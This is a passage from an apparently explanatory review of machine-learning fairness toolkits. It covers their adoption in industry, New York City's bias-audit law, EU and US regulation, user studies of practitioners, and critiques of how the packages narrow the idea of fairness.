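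Customers can encourage or discourage work on fairness and explainability. Some teams in the review found it easier to get support for explaining their models' decisions once managers saw that customers wanted explanations. But an AI engineer in Ecuador told Boufaied and her co-authors that the team discussed priorities with the client and did not measure fairness, because the main concern was performance.

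Some of the methods are also not ready for companies to use. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* rated the maturity of the solutions in 95 studies from 1 to 9, and only 11 reached 8 or 9, meaning the technology is complete or proven in operation. In 82 of the studies, all the authors worked at universities or research centres. In many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners wanted tools designed for their own field, such as medicine or finance.

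Legal risk can persuade managers when an ethical argument does not, especially in companies that already have compliance staff. Even the prospect of a law can lead a company to write policies and hire specialists. However, the review also found that firms in regulated fields such as finance and healthcare often formally required fairness testing without assigning anyone with the right expertise to do it.

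### New York City's audit law

Local Law 144 in New York City requires employers to publish the kind of ratio that toolkits calculate. The law applies to software that replaces or substantially assists human decisions about hiring and promotion. Since July 2023, an employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city that it uses the software.

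The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If the software gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median. For example, if equal numbers of men and women apply, and 55% of the men and 45% of the women score above the median, the impact ratio for women is 0.82. The auditor has to report ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law does not cover age or disability.

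The law does not require an employer to reach any particular ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines would treat that as evidence of adverse impact, and rejected candidates might use the figure in a lawsuit. The law creates more demand for auditors than for toolkits, because an auditor can calculate the ratios with Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360 but could also use a spreadsheet.

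Few employers seem to have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such software. Employers also have considerable freedom to decide whether their software "substantially assists" a decision. Those that decide it does not do not have to publish an audit, and outsiders cannot easily check that judgment.

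Enforcement has been weak. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law mainly in response to complaints, and it received two in the first two years. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. Fines start at up to $500 and rise to $1,500 for repeated violations. These are small sums for a large employer, although each day of use can count as a separate violation.

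Candidates are unlikely to complain about software if they do not know an employer used it. A law of this kind would probably be more effective if employers had to register the software they use, because officials could then see which audits were missing.

### Delayed duties in Europe and weaker federal enforcement in the United States

The EU's AI Act will require companies that develop high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act does not prescribe a metric or toolkit, but a company that has to document its checks may find a standard package convenient.

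The amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The delay gives companies more time to prepare, but it also gives managers less reason to pay for the work now. Existing European laws against discrimination apply in the meantime.

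The US federal government has turned against disparate impact, the doctrine under which a practice can be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to stop prioritising enforcement of rules based on it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, decided to close its pending disparate-impact cases by the end of September. In December the Justice Department withdrew its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

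Workers can still sue over disparate impact because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Many states' laws also allow such suits. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant argues that a company's screening software puts people over 40 at a disadvantage. A federal court in California ruled in May 2025 that other applicants could join the age claim. Companies that make or use such software therefore still have a legal reason to look for gaps between groups, although they may worry that a record of the gaps would help the people suing them.

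## What practitioners do with a toolkit in observed studies

Surveys and interviews can show whether a company uses a fairness toolkit, but they reveal little about how people use it to solve a problem. A few researchers have given practitioners or students a task and recorded what they did. Most participants were new to the toolkits. Many copied example code without examining the choices in it, or tried to make a model fair by deleting the protected attribute, which can leave the gap between groups unchanged.

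### Toolkits compared with practitioners' needs

In *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee and Singh (2021) compared six toolkits, including AI Fairness 360 and Google's What-If Tool, with what people in industry wanted. They began with a focus group to find out which toolkits were well known, then compared their features. They interviewed practitioners who had dealt with fairness problems, asking what an ideal toolkit would do and how well each of the six met that ideal. Finally, they tested the results on a larger group with an anonymous survey.

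Thirunahari, in a set of slides on the paper, groups the shortcomings they found under three headings:

- **Features:** the toolkits covered only part of the process of building a model and gave little information about possible mitigation methods.
- **Fit with the user's own work:** practitioners found it hard to adapt a toolkit to their particular problem or connect it to their existing software.
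- **Ease of use:** the toolkits took a long time to learn, offered little guidance on choosing a metric, and produced results that someone had to translate for non-technical colleagues. Even finding a suitable toolkit was difficult.

These problems are hard to fix all at once. Practitioners complained that some results overwhelmed them with information and that others oversimplified. A toolkit that prints dozens of metrics leaves the user to choose among them, but one that gives a single verdict hides conflicts between metrics. The loan model in the section on metrics, for example, would pass on precision and fail on true positive rates. Lee and Singh warned that a poorly designed toolkit "could engender false confidence in flawed algorithms".

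The other study from that year suggests that this worry is realistic. In *Towards Fairness in Practice*, Richardson and colleagues (2021) asked 20 practitioners to use fairness toolkits to make important decisions in a simulated scenario. According to Mim, the toolkits were Aequitas and Google's Fairness Indicators. Surveys and interviews afterwards showed that the toolkits had strongly influenced the participants' decisions, but the participants saw many faults in how the software presented its results. The researchers used this feedback to write a rubric for judging toolkits.

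The two findings are more worrying together because a confusing chart does more harm when users rely on the software. The default settings can then decide the outcome. For instance, a user who trusts the default limit of 0.8 in Aequitas might approve a model with a ratio of 0.81 and reject one with 0.79, although chance could easily explain the difference.

### Eleven practitioners and a tutoring model

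In 2022, Deng and colleagues carried out the first in-depth study of practitioners using the toolkits. They recruited eleven practitioners who had never used a fairness toolkit, gave them data on students at Portuguese schools, and asked them to build a model for deciding which students should get extra tutoring. The participants tried Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 and said what they were thinking as they worked. The researchers then surveyed 56 more practitioners to find out whether others shared the participants' habits. Lee and Singh also co-authored this study, so it is not fully independent of their earlier one.

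Nine of the eleven recognised sex as a sensitive feature. Seven of those nine tried to deal with possible bias by removing or ignoring such features. None of the seven considered that other columns might act as proxies for sex.

Their idea has some basis in law. *Fairkit, fairkit, on the wall, who's the fairest of them all?* (Johnson, Bartola and colleagues, 2023) explains that computer scientists have turned the legal concept of disparate treatment into a formal rule, which a model satisfies if it was trained without the protected attribute. The paper adds that the rule often fails in practice because of proxies such as names and postal codes.

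An invented example shows how the gap can persist. A school has 100 girls and 100 boys, and 40 in each group need tutoring. Struggling boys tend to skip classes, while most struggling girls keep attending. The model's inputs are each student's sex and whether the student is often absent.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 100 | 100 |
| Need tutoring | 40 | 40 |
| Often absent | 20 | 50 |
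| Often absent and need tutoring | 15 | 35 |

Among students who are often absent, 75% of the girls and 70% of the boys need tutoring. Among the rest, 31% of the girls and 10% of the boys do. With a threshold of 50%, the model selects the 70 students who are often absent. They include 88% of the boys who need tutoring but only 38% of the girls who do.

Now the practitioner deletes the sex column, so the model can distinguish students only by whether they are often absent. Of the students who are often absent, 71% need tutoring, compared with 23% of the others. The model picks the same 70 students, and the gap is still 50 percentage points.

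Deleting the sex column can even widen the gap between girls and boys. Suppose the school has 110 places and fills them in order of estimated need. If the model uses each student's sex, the 40 extra places go to girls who attend regularly, because they are the most likely of the remaining students to need help. The school then reaches about 69% of the girls in need and 88% of the boys. Without the sex column, the model gives all the remaining students the same estimate. If the school picks 40 of them at random, it reaches about 57% of the girls in need and 91% of the boys. A school with legal reasons not to use sex in this way needs another input, such as test marks, that shows which girls are struggling.

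A practitioner who deletes the sex column from the dataset can no longer measure the gap between men and women. They can instead leave sex out of the model's inputs but keep it in the dataset for testing. Fairlearn makes this fairly easy, because the user supplies the group labels separately from the model's inputs.

### Changing the problem to suit the package

Seven participants in the tutoring study first planned to build a regression model, which predicts a number, such as a student's final grade. Five of them later switched to classification because the toolkits supported it better. Most of the toolkits' ready-made metrics are for yes-or-no decisions.

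Switching from predicting grades to predicting pass or fail can affect who gets help. Portuguese schools mark on a scale from 0 to 20, and 10 is a pass. A model that predicts grades can rank a student heading for a 3 ahead of one heading for a 9 when the school decides who needs help most. If the practitioner converts the grades to "pass" and "fail", both students are fails in the training data, so the model no longer learns which of them is further behind, which a school with few places would want to know. Classification may still be the better choice for some schools, but these participants chose it because of what the software could do.

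Most participants also copied example code from the toolkits, but only one of them reasoned about the choices it contained. Those choices matter because whoever wrote the example chose a protected attribute, a favourable outcome, a metric and perhaps a mitigation method for a different dataset and decision.

The favourable outcome is especially easy to get wrong in the tutoring task, because failing a course is bad for a student but a prediction of failure brings extra help. In the invented school, the model offers tutoring to 20% of girls and 50% of boys. If tutoring counts as the favourable outcome, the girls' rate is 0.4 times the boys', which suggests that girls are losing out. If the copied code treats a predicted pass as favourable, the ratio is 1.6 and girls appear better off.

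Copying examples is normal in programming, and toolkit makers publish them partly for that purpose, so they could put warnings in the example code itself. A reminder in a code comment to check which outcome is favourable will probably reach more people than a warning on a separate page of the user guide.

In the survey, 82% of respondents said they wanted to learn the concepts behind fairness, but of the 24 respondents who were asked, 58% said they would look for the fastest solution. The same person can want both, and an approaching deadline may determine which they act on. The 58% figure is also imprecise, because even if the 24 people had been a random sample of practitioners, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 76%.

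The interviews are even less suitable for estimating how common a mistake is. Seven out of nine is compatible with a true share between about 45% and 94%, again assuming a random sample. Small studies are much better for finding out which mistakes people make. If one new user in five makes a particular mistake, a group of eleven has a 91% chance of including at least one person who makes it.

The effect of the artificial task on the results is harder to judge. The participants had no colleagues to consult, no teachers who knew the students, and little time to learn unfamiliar software, so they may have made more mistakes than they would at work. But they also knew that the researchers were interested in fairness, and no manager was waiting for a finished product. Some practitioners might be less careful in their ordinary jobs. The researchers recommended that toolkits do more to help practitioners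 relate fairness to the particular application, explain the results to colleagues, and work on them together.

### A different design, tested on students

Some of the behaviour in the tutoring study was a response to the software, so a different design might lead to different results. Johnson and colleagues tested this with fairkit-learn, a toolkit they built on AI Fairness 360 and scikit-learn. According to their paper, neither IBM nor Microsoft had at the time published a peer-reviewed evaluation comparing its toolkit with other tools.

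AI Fairness 360 users who want to compare many models have to write the comparison code themselves. Fairkit-learn automates the comparison. The user lists algorithms, settings, thresholds and mitigation methods, and the software trains a model for each combination. It then plots a fairness metric against a measure of quality, such as accuracy.

The chart leaves out any model that another one beats on both measures. If one model is 78% accurate with a selection-rate ratio of 0.7, nobody would have a reason to choose another that is 77% accurate with a ratio of 0.6, so the chart omits the weaker model. The remaining models are called the Pareto-optimal set, and moving from one to another always means giving up some fairness or some accuracy.

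In one example, the researchers trained about 80 models on the COMPAS data, and seven remained in the chart. A user could see that reducing accuracy from 68% to 63% would raise the ratio from 0.45 to 0.69. The chart also showed that random forests, an ordinary type of model, tended to be fairer on these data than models trained with adversarial debiasing, a method designed to improve fairness. By contrast, an AI Fairness 360 tutorial on the same data has five charts that each show one fairness metric before and after mitigation, but none shows the effect on accuracy.

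The experiment involved 54 students on an advanced software engineering course, 30 of them undergraduates. They completed three tasks as homework, using scikit-learn, AI Fairness 360 and fairkit-learn in different orders. Each task came with a tutorial and a different dataset (COMPAS, German Credit or Adult). In each task, the students had to find the most accurate model, the fairest model and the one that best balanced accuracy and fairness.

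When the students looked only for the fairest model, they generally did best with AI Fairness 360. When they looked for a balance between fairness and accuracy, they chose fairer models with fairkit-learn than with either of the other tools, and lost almost no accuracy. On the Adult data, the balanced models they chose with fairkit-learn were both fairer and more accurate. The results therefore depended on whether the tool's design suited the task.

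Johnson and colleagues also report that people can use fairkit-learn to select models up to 67% fairer and 10% more accurate than those they would likely train with scikit-learn. But the accuracy gain appears in a comparison with scikit-learn models on their default settings, which an automatic search can easily beat. When the students themselves chose balanced models with scikit-learn, those models were about as accurate overall as the ones they chose with fairkit-learn.

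A fairness requirement could make a model more accurate, even though it rules out some models. People rarely find the most accurate model possible, and the researchers suggest that the requirement makes them look at more candidates, some of which may be both fairer and more accurate.

### What people do without a fairness tool

Scikit-learn has no fairness metrics, so when the students worked with it, they had to rely on their own understanding of fairness. Twenty-five of them used a metric to find the fairest model. For 21 of those, the metric was accuracy or something closely related, and only four used what the researchers considered fairness metrics. Eight students chose the model with the highest accuracy because they thought it would handle bias better, while three chose one with low accuracy because they thought fairness required giving up some accuracy.

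Another 15 students said they had made an educated guess. Two of them thought the fairest model was the one that reached the highest accuracy in the shortest time. At least one of the professionals interviewed by Boufaied and colleagues also judged fairness by accuracy.

This is good evidence that a toolkit can prevent an elementary mistake by giving users a number that compares groups, but weaker evidence that it improves their judgement. Fairkit-learn did much of the searching for the students, and some still failed to choose the fairest model when they had the information to identify it.

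The experiment has other weaknesses. Johnson and colleagues were testing their own tool. Only one of the 54 students had worked in industry as a data scientist. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier research in which students and professionals performed similarly on programming tasks, but choosing a fairness metric also takes knowledge of the field where the model will be used. One task compared men and women in the German Credit data, which don't reliably identify an applicant's sex. When software compares thousands of models, the best scores are likely to be partly due to chance, so a practitioner should test the chosen model again on fresh records.

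### What has changed since

Toolkit makers have dealt with some of the problems that practitioners reported in 2021 and 2022. Aequitas could only audit models then, but in 2024 Jesus and colleagues extended it so that users can also compare mitigation methods and apply the one that suits their goals. Fairlearn's current user guide explains when each main metric is appropriate, which provides some of the guidance that Lee and Singh's participants found lacking.

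Other complaints have barely changed. *Bita* (2025), which presents a conversational assistant for fairness testing, cites evaluations that found broken dependencies (required software that no longer works with the package), thin documentation and the assumption that users are experts in machine learning. It also reports that few people have adopted the tools, many of which still do not fit the way companies work. Such an assistant might make the packages easier to learn. But if it also writes the code, users could accept its choice of metric or favourable outcome as readily as participants in the tutoring study accepted the choices in the examples.

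The standard packages still fit some products poorly. *Fairness Practices in Industry* (2025) reports interviews with 11 practitioners at large technology companies who build recommender systems, which suggest items such as songs or films. The practitioners relied on metrics they found intuitive instead of metrics from the academic literature, and preferred to look at several dimensions of bias rather than only at demographic groups.

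Spotify's *Lessons Learned from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in Practice* (2022) describes how the music service's researchers were excited by the first toolkits and worked with product teams to find out which ones could handle its recommendation systems. They concluded that the toolkits needed more work before they would be effective in practice.

Spotify also developed a broader internal review, in which the people responsible for a product examine how it might affect listeners and creators and plan any changes. The company assessed more than a hundred systems in less than a year. The reviews are meant to show where closer investigation is needed, not to replace technical tests. Unlike participants in the tutoring study, who began with a dataset and a package, Spotify's reviewers begin with the product and the people it affects. Spotify was describing its own work and did not publish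 enough detail for outsiders to judge how much fairer its recommendations became.

Even a toolkit that suits the product does not guarantee careful work. Balayn and colleagues (2023) asked 30 practitioners with varied backgrounds to develop a model. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, they report that toolkits could make practitioners' work either better or worse, and that personal and organisational factors mattered a great deal.

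## How packaging can narrow what counts as fair

Critics of fairness toolkits worry that the packages narrow people's idea of fairness to what software can calculate. They argue that a package contains only what its developers can compute for any user from outcomes, decisions and group labels, and that users then mistake the list of metrics for the whole subject. Eventually, the critics say, people take a passing score to mean that a system is fair and stop looking for other problems.

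An algorithmic harm is any harm that a machine-learning system causes or reinforces. Comparing the system's outputs across groups would not reveal all of these harms, and the ones it misses can be serious. Toolkit makers readily admit that their metrics cover only some algorithmic harms, but people disagree about whether using a toolkit makes its users less likely to notice the rest.

### Why packages leave out the setting

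Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, trace the first step in this narrowing to abstraction, the practice in computer science of describing a system only by its inputs and outputs. They argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as courts and labour markets, of which a model is only one part. Two of the five authors had helped to invent the disparate impact remover, a method in AI Fairness 360, so they were partly criticising their own work.

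Many US courts use a risk score to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing. A judge sees the score and decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. Suppose the program recommends detaining 30% of the defendants in each of two groups. Judges follow every recommendation for group B but release a third of the group A defendants it recommends detaining. The courts then detain 20% of group A and 30% of group B, although a toolkit would report equal selection rates for the program. Selbst and his co-authors, whose main example is this kind of risk score, call this problem the "framing trap". An analyst can avoid it by applying the same metric to the judges' decisions, if the courts record them.

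The "portability trap" is harder to avoid, because people value a package for working in many settings. The same function can compare selection rates for loans and for bail, but the mistakes have very different consequences. An employer who wrongly shortlists a candidate loses an hour on an interview, whereas a court that wrongly treats a defendant as high-risk may keep someone in jail. The fairness tree in Aequitas helps users account for such differences, but every branch ends in a metric.

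A model can also change the setting in which people use it, which is called the "ripple effect trap". Punishment has at least seven recognised purposes, including deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution. A risk score at sentencing estimates only how likely someone is to reoffend. Judges who see one every day may start to give that risk more weight than the other purposes, and tests of the score's error rates would not detect the change.

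Selbst and colleagues borrow the idea of "closure" from the study of technology, where it means that people agree a problem is solved and move on, sometimes because they have redefined it to suit a solution they already have. Some toolkit documentation encourages closure. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) quote the Aequitas documentation, according to which the report will "evaluate the current model as fair" if the model passes every metric.

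### Harms that the metrics do not show

Fairness toolkits leave out the most basic question, whether a system should exist. Before building a risk score, a court could consider releasing everyone charged with a non-violent offence, which would make many of the predictions unnecessary. Designers who start from the software never compare it with such alternatives, a mistake that Selbst and his co-authors call the "solutionism trap".

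The metrics also do not measure how an organisation treats people while it reaches a decision. An employer who dismisses someone because of their race breaks the law, but dismissing the same person for another reason may be legal, though the outcome is the same. If a court gave defence lawyers a formal chance to challenge a client's risk score, defendants might reasonably think the system was fairer, but the score's error rates would not change. Treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness is the fifth trap, the "formalism trap".

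The same kind of error can hurt some people much more than others. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 20 of every 100 good borrowers in each of two groups. In group A, 18 of the 20 have savings or relatives to fall back on, and two take out high-interest loans. In group B, five have savings or relatives to fall back on, and 15 take out high-interest loans. The true positive rate is 80% in both groups, so the model satisfies equal opportunity.

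A model can affect people who are not in its data. A hospital might predict which patients will need to return and send the others home earlier. If relatives then have to give up work to look after those patients, comparing error rates between groups of patients would not reveal the harm, because the relatives are not in the hospital's dataset.

Making a model can also cause harm, whatever its outputs. In their 2026 review of industry studies, Deng and colleagues report that workers who label training data, especially in poorer countries, have often had bad conditions and little recognition. Other researchers object to training data that invade people's privacy and to the energy used in training. A speech recogniser could work equally well for every accent and still depend on underpaid labellers.

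Toolkits could cover some harms more easily than others. If a bank knew what happened to the applicants it refused, it could weight each mistake by the harm it caused, and Fairlearn lets users define metrics of this kind. But collecting more data would not settle whether a court needs risk scores.

### Where the narrow definition came from

Wong and his co-authors studied what kind of work AI ethics toolkits call for. In 2021 they searched for toolkits as a practitioner might, found 57 candidates and examined 27 closely. The sample included AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn, Aequitas and the What-If Tool, but was not limited to fairness software. Only 11 contained open-source code, and others consisted of worksheets, checklists or discussion cards.

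Most of the toolkits presented ethics as technical work for individual technical staff. Many also urged users to consult the people a system might affect, but few explained how to find those people or what to do if a manager disagreed with them. The researchers read documents and did not observe anyone using the toolkits, so their study is good evidence of what the toolkits encourage, but it cannot show that users came to see fairness more narrowly.

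Packaging may not be the original cause of this narrow view of fairness. In *Fairness Across Fields*, Valença and de Souza Santos (2026) compared 45 reviews of fairness research in software engineering with 25 papers from fields such as sociology, law and communication. All 45 reviews defined fairness by how a system distributes its results, and only 19 also mentioned whether the process was fair. Just 11 discussed toolkits as a way to promote fairness, so the definition was common well beyond the literature on toolkits.

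In the second group, 23 of the 25 papers treated fairness as shaped by history and unequal power. Seven argued that some technologies, such as surveillance systems, cannot be made fair and that people should refuse to build them. The selection of papers exaggerates the contrast between the groups, because the search terms for the second group included "injustice" and "algorithmic harm", and the selection rules favoured critiques of engineers' methods. Even so, all of the software engineering reviews covered the distribution of results, while more than half left out the process.

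Toolkit developers mostly packaged a definition of fairness that researchers were already using, but they may have helped to spread it, since a practitioner can install a package without reading the research. According to the 2026 review, most tools for responsible AI still concentrate on a model's outputs, and practitioners have little support for earlier stages such as defining the problem or labelling the data. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) cites a review of AI ethics toolkits that found the values of solidarity and environmental sustainability consistently missing.

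### A test with 30 practitioners

*Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* tests the narrowing argument most directly. Of its 30 participants, 20 had already used Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360, and 10 had no practical experience with fairness work. The researchers chose healthcare tasks because they raise many kinds of harm and are less familiar from fairness research than credit or criminal justice.

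All participants received data from a hospital that wanted to predict which patients would return within 30 days. They described aloud how they would build and check a model, and the researchers supplied prepared code to save time. The ten newcomers then had a tutorial on one of the two toolkits and did a second task, for an insurer that wanted to predict whether people would make low or high use of medical services. This design let the researchers compare the newcomers' first and second attempts, and also compare people with and without experience of toolkits.

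Before the tutorial, in the first task, most of the newcomers did not think to check whether the model treated groups differently. After it, in the second task, they discussed possible unfairness in the model's predictions, trade-offs between metrics, and ways to reduce a gap. One said that seeing the toolkit work had shown that "there's bias everywhere". The experienced users valued the toolkits mainly because they saved time and helped them explain fairness to colleagues who could not code.

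The researchers found no evidence that the toolkits led participants to think more or less about wider sources of harm, such as the model's purpose or the conditions behind the data.

The study found that 12 of its 30 participants took the toolkits at face value. These participants ran every available metric without considering what each meant, or declared a model satisfactory because a few metrics, often picked arbitrarily, had reached certain values.

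| Experience with fairness | Participants | Took the toolkit at face value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 |
| Moderate | 9 | 4 |
| Extensive | 11 | 2 |

Among the more experienced participants, 55% voiced concerns about toolkits. Some feared that toolkits would discourage critical thinking or encourage faith in technical fixes. One complained that for many companies fairness is "just a small checkbox".

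### What the study can show about cause

The before-and-after comparison has no control group. Between the two tasks, the newcomers took a tutorial, but they also practised on a similar problem and talked to researchers interested in harm. One newcomer said the discussion had changed their perspective more than the toolkit had. The tutorial very likely helped people think of comparing groups, since it taught them how, but the study cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of the conversation.

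The comparison between newcomers and experienced users has a different weakness. The researchers didn't assign people to use a toolkit, and people who choose to work on fairness may already be more thoughtful about it. The groups were also so small that chance could explain the differences. If experience made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 6 of 10 people and 2 of 11 would still occur about 8% of the time.

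The finding on wider harms is even weaker evidence against the narrowing argument. If a toolkit caused one newcomer in ten to overlook a harm they would otherwise have noticed, a group of ten would include nobody affected about a third of the time. The interviewers' questions about harm may also have reminded participants to think about it, which could hide a narrowing effect. Two hours is also a short time to lose the habit of thinking about harm. The experienced users showed no sign of having lost it, but the researchers did not know how those users had thought before they first used a toolkit.

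The exercise also did not place participants within an organisation. The last step of the narrowing argument is largely about what happens in organisations, for instance when a manager points to a score of 0.85 and ends the discussion. Interviews with individual practitioners cannot show how often that happens.

A better test would randomly assign people to a toolkit tutorial or an equally long lesson on something else, then count the harms they mention in a new task. It would need many more participants, about 90 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 30% in the share who mention a wider harm. Only two of the 161 industry studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included a controlled experiment.

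### The case for the toolkits

Most of the newcomers had not considered fairness at all in the first task, so they do not fit the narrowing argument, which implies that people would have thought more broadly without the software. A package that leads someone to compare groups they had ignored has widened that person's view, even if it is still too narrow. Three newcomers with long experience of machine learning were exceptions. They thought of harms without help and checked subgroups, even though they had never heard of equalized odds.

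People who take a toolkit at face value may also be following habits they already had. One participant said the toolkit had not changed their view, because they "already believed in what the techniques could do". Some people with little experience of machine learning were just as uncritical of accuracy, the most familiar metric. Some students in the fairkit-learn experiment made a similar mistake without any fairness software when they picked the most accurate model as the fairest.

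A long list of metrics can even teach people that fairness is complicated. One participant thought the toolkits' greatest benefit was making practitioners realise that "this is not a topic where we just do the same five steps". Critics fear the opposite reaction to the same kind of software. This is only one person's opinion, but it shows that the effect of a long list depends on the reader.

The developers' warnings about scope also count in their favour. Fairlearn's documentation, for example, describes fairness as a "sociotechnical" problem, involving people and institutions as well as software. Wong and colleagues give the toolkits credit for such statements but point out that their functions remain technical. A user who skips the introduction and follows the code examples will learn about the metrics without seeing the caveat.

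Training may matter more than the tool. All ten participants who had discussed fairness with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines chose metrics to suit the case, but seven of the ten newcomers, and half of those who had learned about the metrics mainly from code, looked at every metric without considering its meaning. Balayn and colleagues also found no notable difference between users of Fairlearn and users of AI Fairness 360 in how they thought about harm. If software design were the main influence, one might expect such different packages to produce different habits, though with so few people only a large difference would have shown.

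Employers influence what people do with this knowledge. Participants said that companies rarely set requirements about harm and that whoever commissions a model usually decides whether to use that model. One recalled telling a manager in a job interview that a music service should recommend songs worth hearing. The manager called this idealistic and said the company was "all about revenue". The 2026 review, which Balayn co-wrote, likewise reports that practitioners blame box-ticking on a lack of time and staff.

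The evidence partly supports the claim that toolkits narrow what counts as fair. Toolkits leave out important harms, and many inexperienced users do not question the metrics. But nobody has yet shown that using a toolkit makes people overlook harms they would otherwise have seen.

### Warnings and guidance

The easiest remedy is to add warnings to the software. Balayn and her co-authors suggest pop-up messages and checks that make users stop and think about harm. They doubt that warnings alone will be enough, because practitioners sometimes ignore the ones Fairlearn already has. Their study did not test this properly, since the newcomers never saw those warnings during the tutorial.

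A large randomised trial offers better evidence, although it did not involve a fairness toolkit. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (*Biased Programmers?*, 2020) asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to write programs that predict people's mathematical ability from the kind of information found in a job application. Most were attending a university bootcamp, and the rest were freelancers. Each applied their program to 20,000 people whose test results the researchers already knew.

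The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. One group received training data from a representative sample of people. The other three received data from an unrepresentative sample, a common flaw in real projects. Of these three, one got no further help, one got a short reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one got the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

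The reminder made predictions more accurate, mostly by making the errors less erratic, but it did little to reduce bias, meaning errors that lean consistently in one direction. Engineers who understood the paper did reduce bias, but most of those who received it did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had only the reminder. Better data helped most, and a third of that benefit came from engineers with good data working harder and responding more to incentives.

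The trial measured errors in predictions, so it cannot show whether a warning would make anyone question the purpose of a system. But it suggests that toolkit makers should not expect much from a caution at the top of a web page, and that even correct, readable and detailed guidance can fail if no one makes sure that people understand it.

### Worked cases and checklists

Worked cases might help more, because they let people practise judgement on a realistic problem. In the healthcare study, one participant who had learned about ethics through cases identified several harms, while four who had taken courses that introduced toolkits mentioned none. Several newcomers also said that specific questions from the interviewers had made them reconsider, for instance, whether removing one column also removes its proxies. These anecdotes are encouraging, but five people on different courses cannot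 show which teaching method works. A useful set of cases would include some in which the right decision is to abandon the model, since few software tutorials end that way.

Checklists can raise matters that a package cannot compute. Selbst and his co-authors propose that designers go through the five traps before they build anything, beginning with the most basic:

1. Is a technical solution appropriate here at all?
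2. Will the tool change its surroundings so much that it no longer solves the original problem?
3. Can it allow for fair procedures, differences in context and disagreement about what is fair?
4. Do its assumptions match the place where people will use it?
5. Does the test of fairness include the people and institutions that help to produce the outcome?

The paper proposes that designers consider stopping at any of these points and record the limitations they find. It does not test the list, but companies seem willing to use checklists of some kind. Early studies found that practitioners rarely used them, but in a 2024 study described in the review by Deng and colleagues, data scientists and product managers were adapting the items on a fairness checklist and building them into their routines.

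This is evidence that people use checklists, but it doesn't show whether their products became less harmful. A checklist can also become the box-ticking exercise that critics fear toolkits will become, especially if a team fills it in just before a launch. The first question on the list is useful only if the person answering it has the authority to say no.

### Involving the people affected

Another way to widen the definition of fairness is to ask the people a system will assess. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) worked with 18 people who had no training in AI, most of whom had taken out a loan. The participants examined a model that rated people's credit and explained in their own words what would make it fair. The researchers then introduced eight standard metrics as examples and helped each person turn their ideas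 into tests that software could run.

The participants produced varied criteria that covered the model's process as well as its results. With the software, they could require, for example, that sex have no influence on a rating, or that being a foreign worker count for less than credit history. They could also combine metrics, choose the groups to compare and set their own limits. So a package does not have to confine users to a fixed list of criteria, although this one relied heavily on human help. Sessions averaged about 95 minutes, and when the software could not express an idea, a researcher wrote the code on the spot.

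The results do not show that a bank would accept such criteria or that applicants would be better off. The researchers recruited participants through a university, and the ratings came from the German Credit data, which do not reliably record sex. Some criteria may also fail to do what people want. A rule that sex must not influence the rating can leave a gap between men and women, as the tutoring example showed, so the public still needs technical advice. The study also asked people only how to judge a credit model, not whether a lender should use one.

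Companies find this kind of involvement difficult. Deng and colleagues report that firms increasingly consult the users of their products, but mostly late in development and indirectly, for example through designers or customer service. The users may also be the wrong people to ask. For example, loan officers use credit-scoring models, but the results affect applicants. Firms that want to reach particular groups, such as ethnic minorities, may lack the demographic data to find them, and managers are often reluctant to show unfinished systems to outsiders.

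Consultation also does little if nobody has to act on it. Wong and his co-authors recommend that toolkits help workers press for changes together, rather than leave each engineer to raise concerns alone. Only one of the 27 toolkits they studied offered resources for organising at work. People outside a company have even less influence over its decisions. Amsterdam, for example, went ahead with its pilot although the committee of benefit recipients had called for the project to end.
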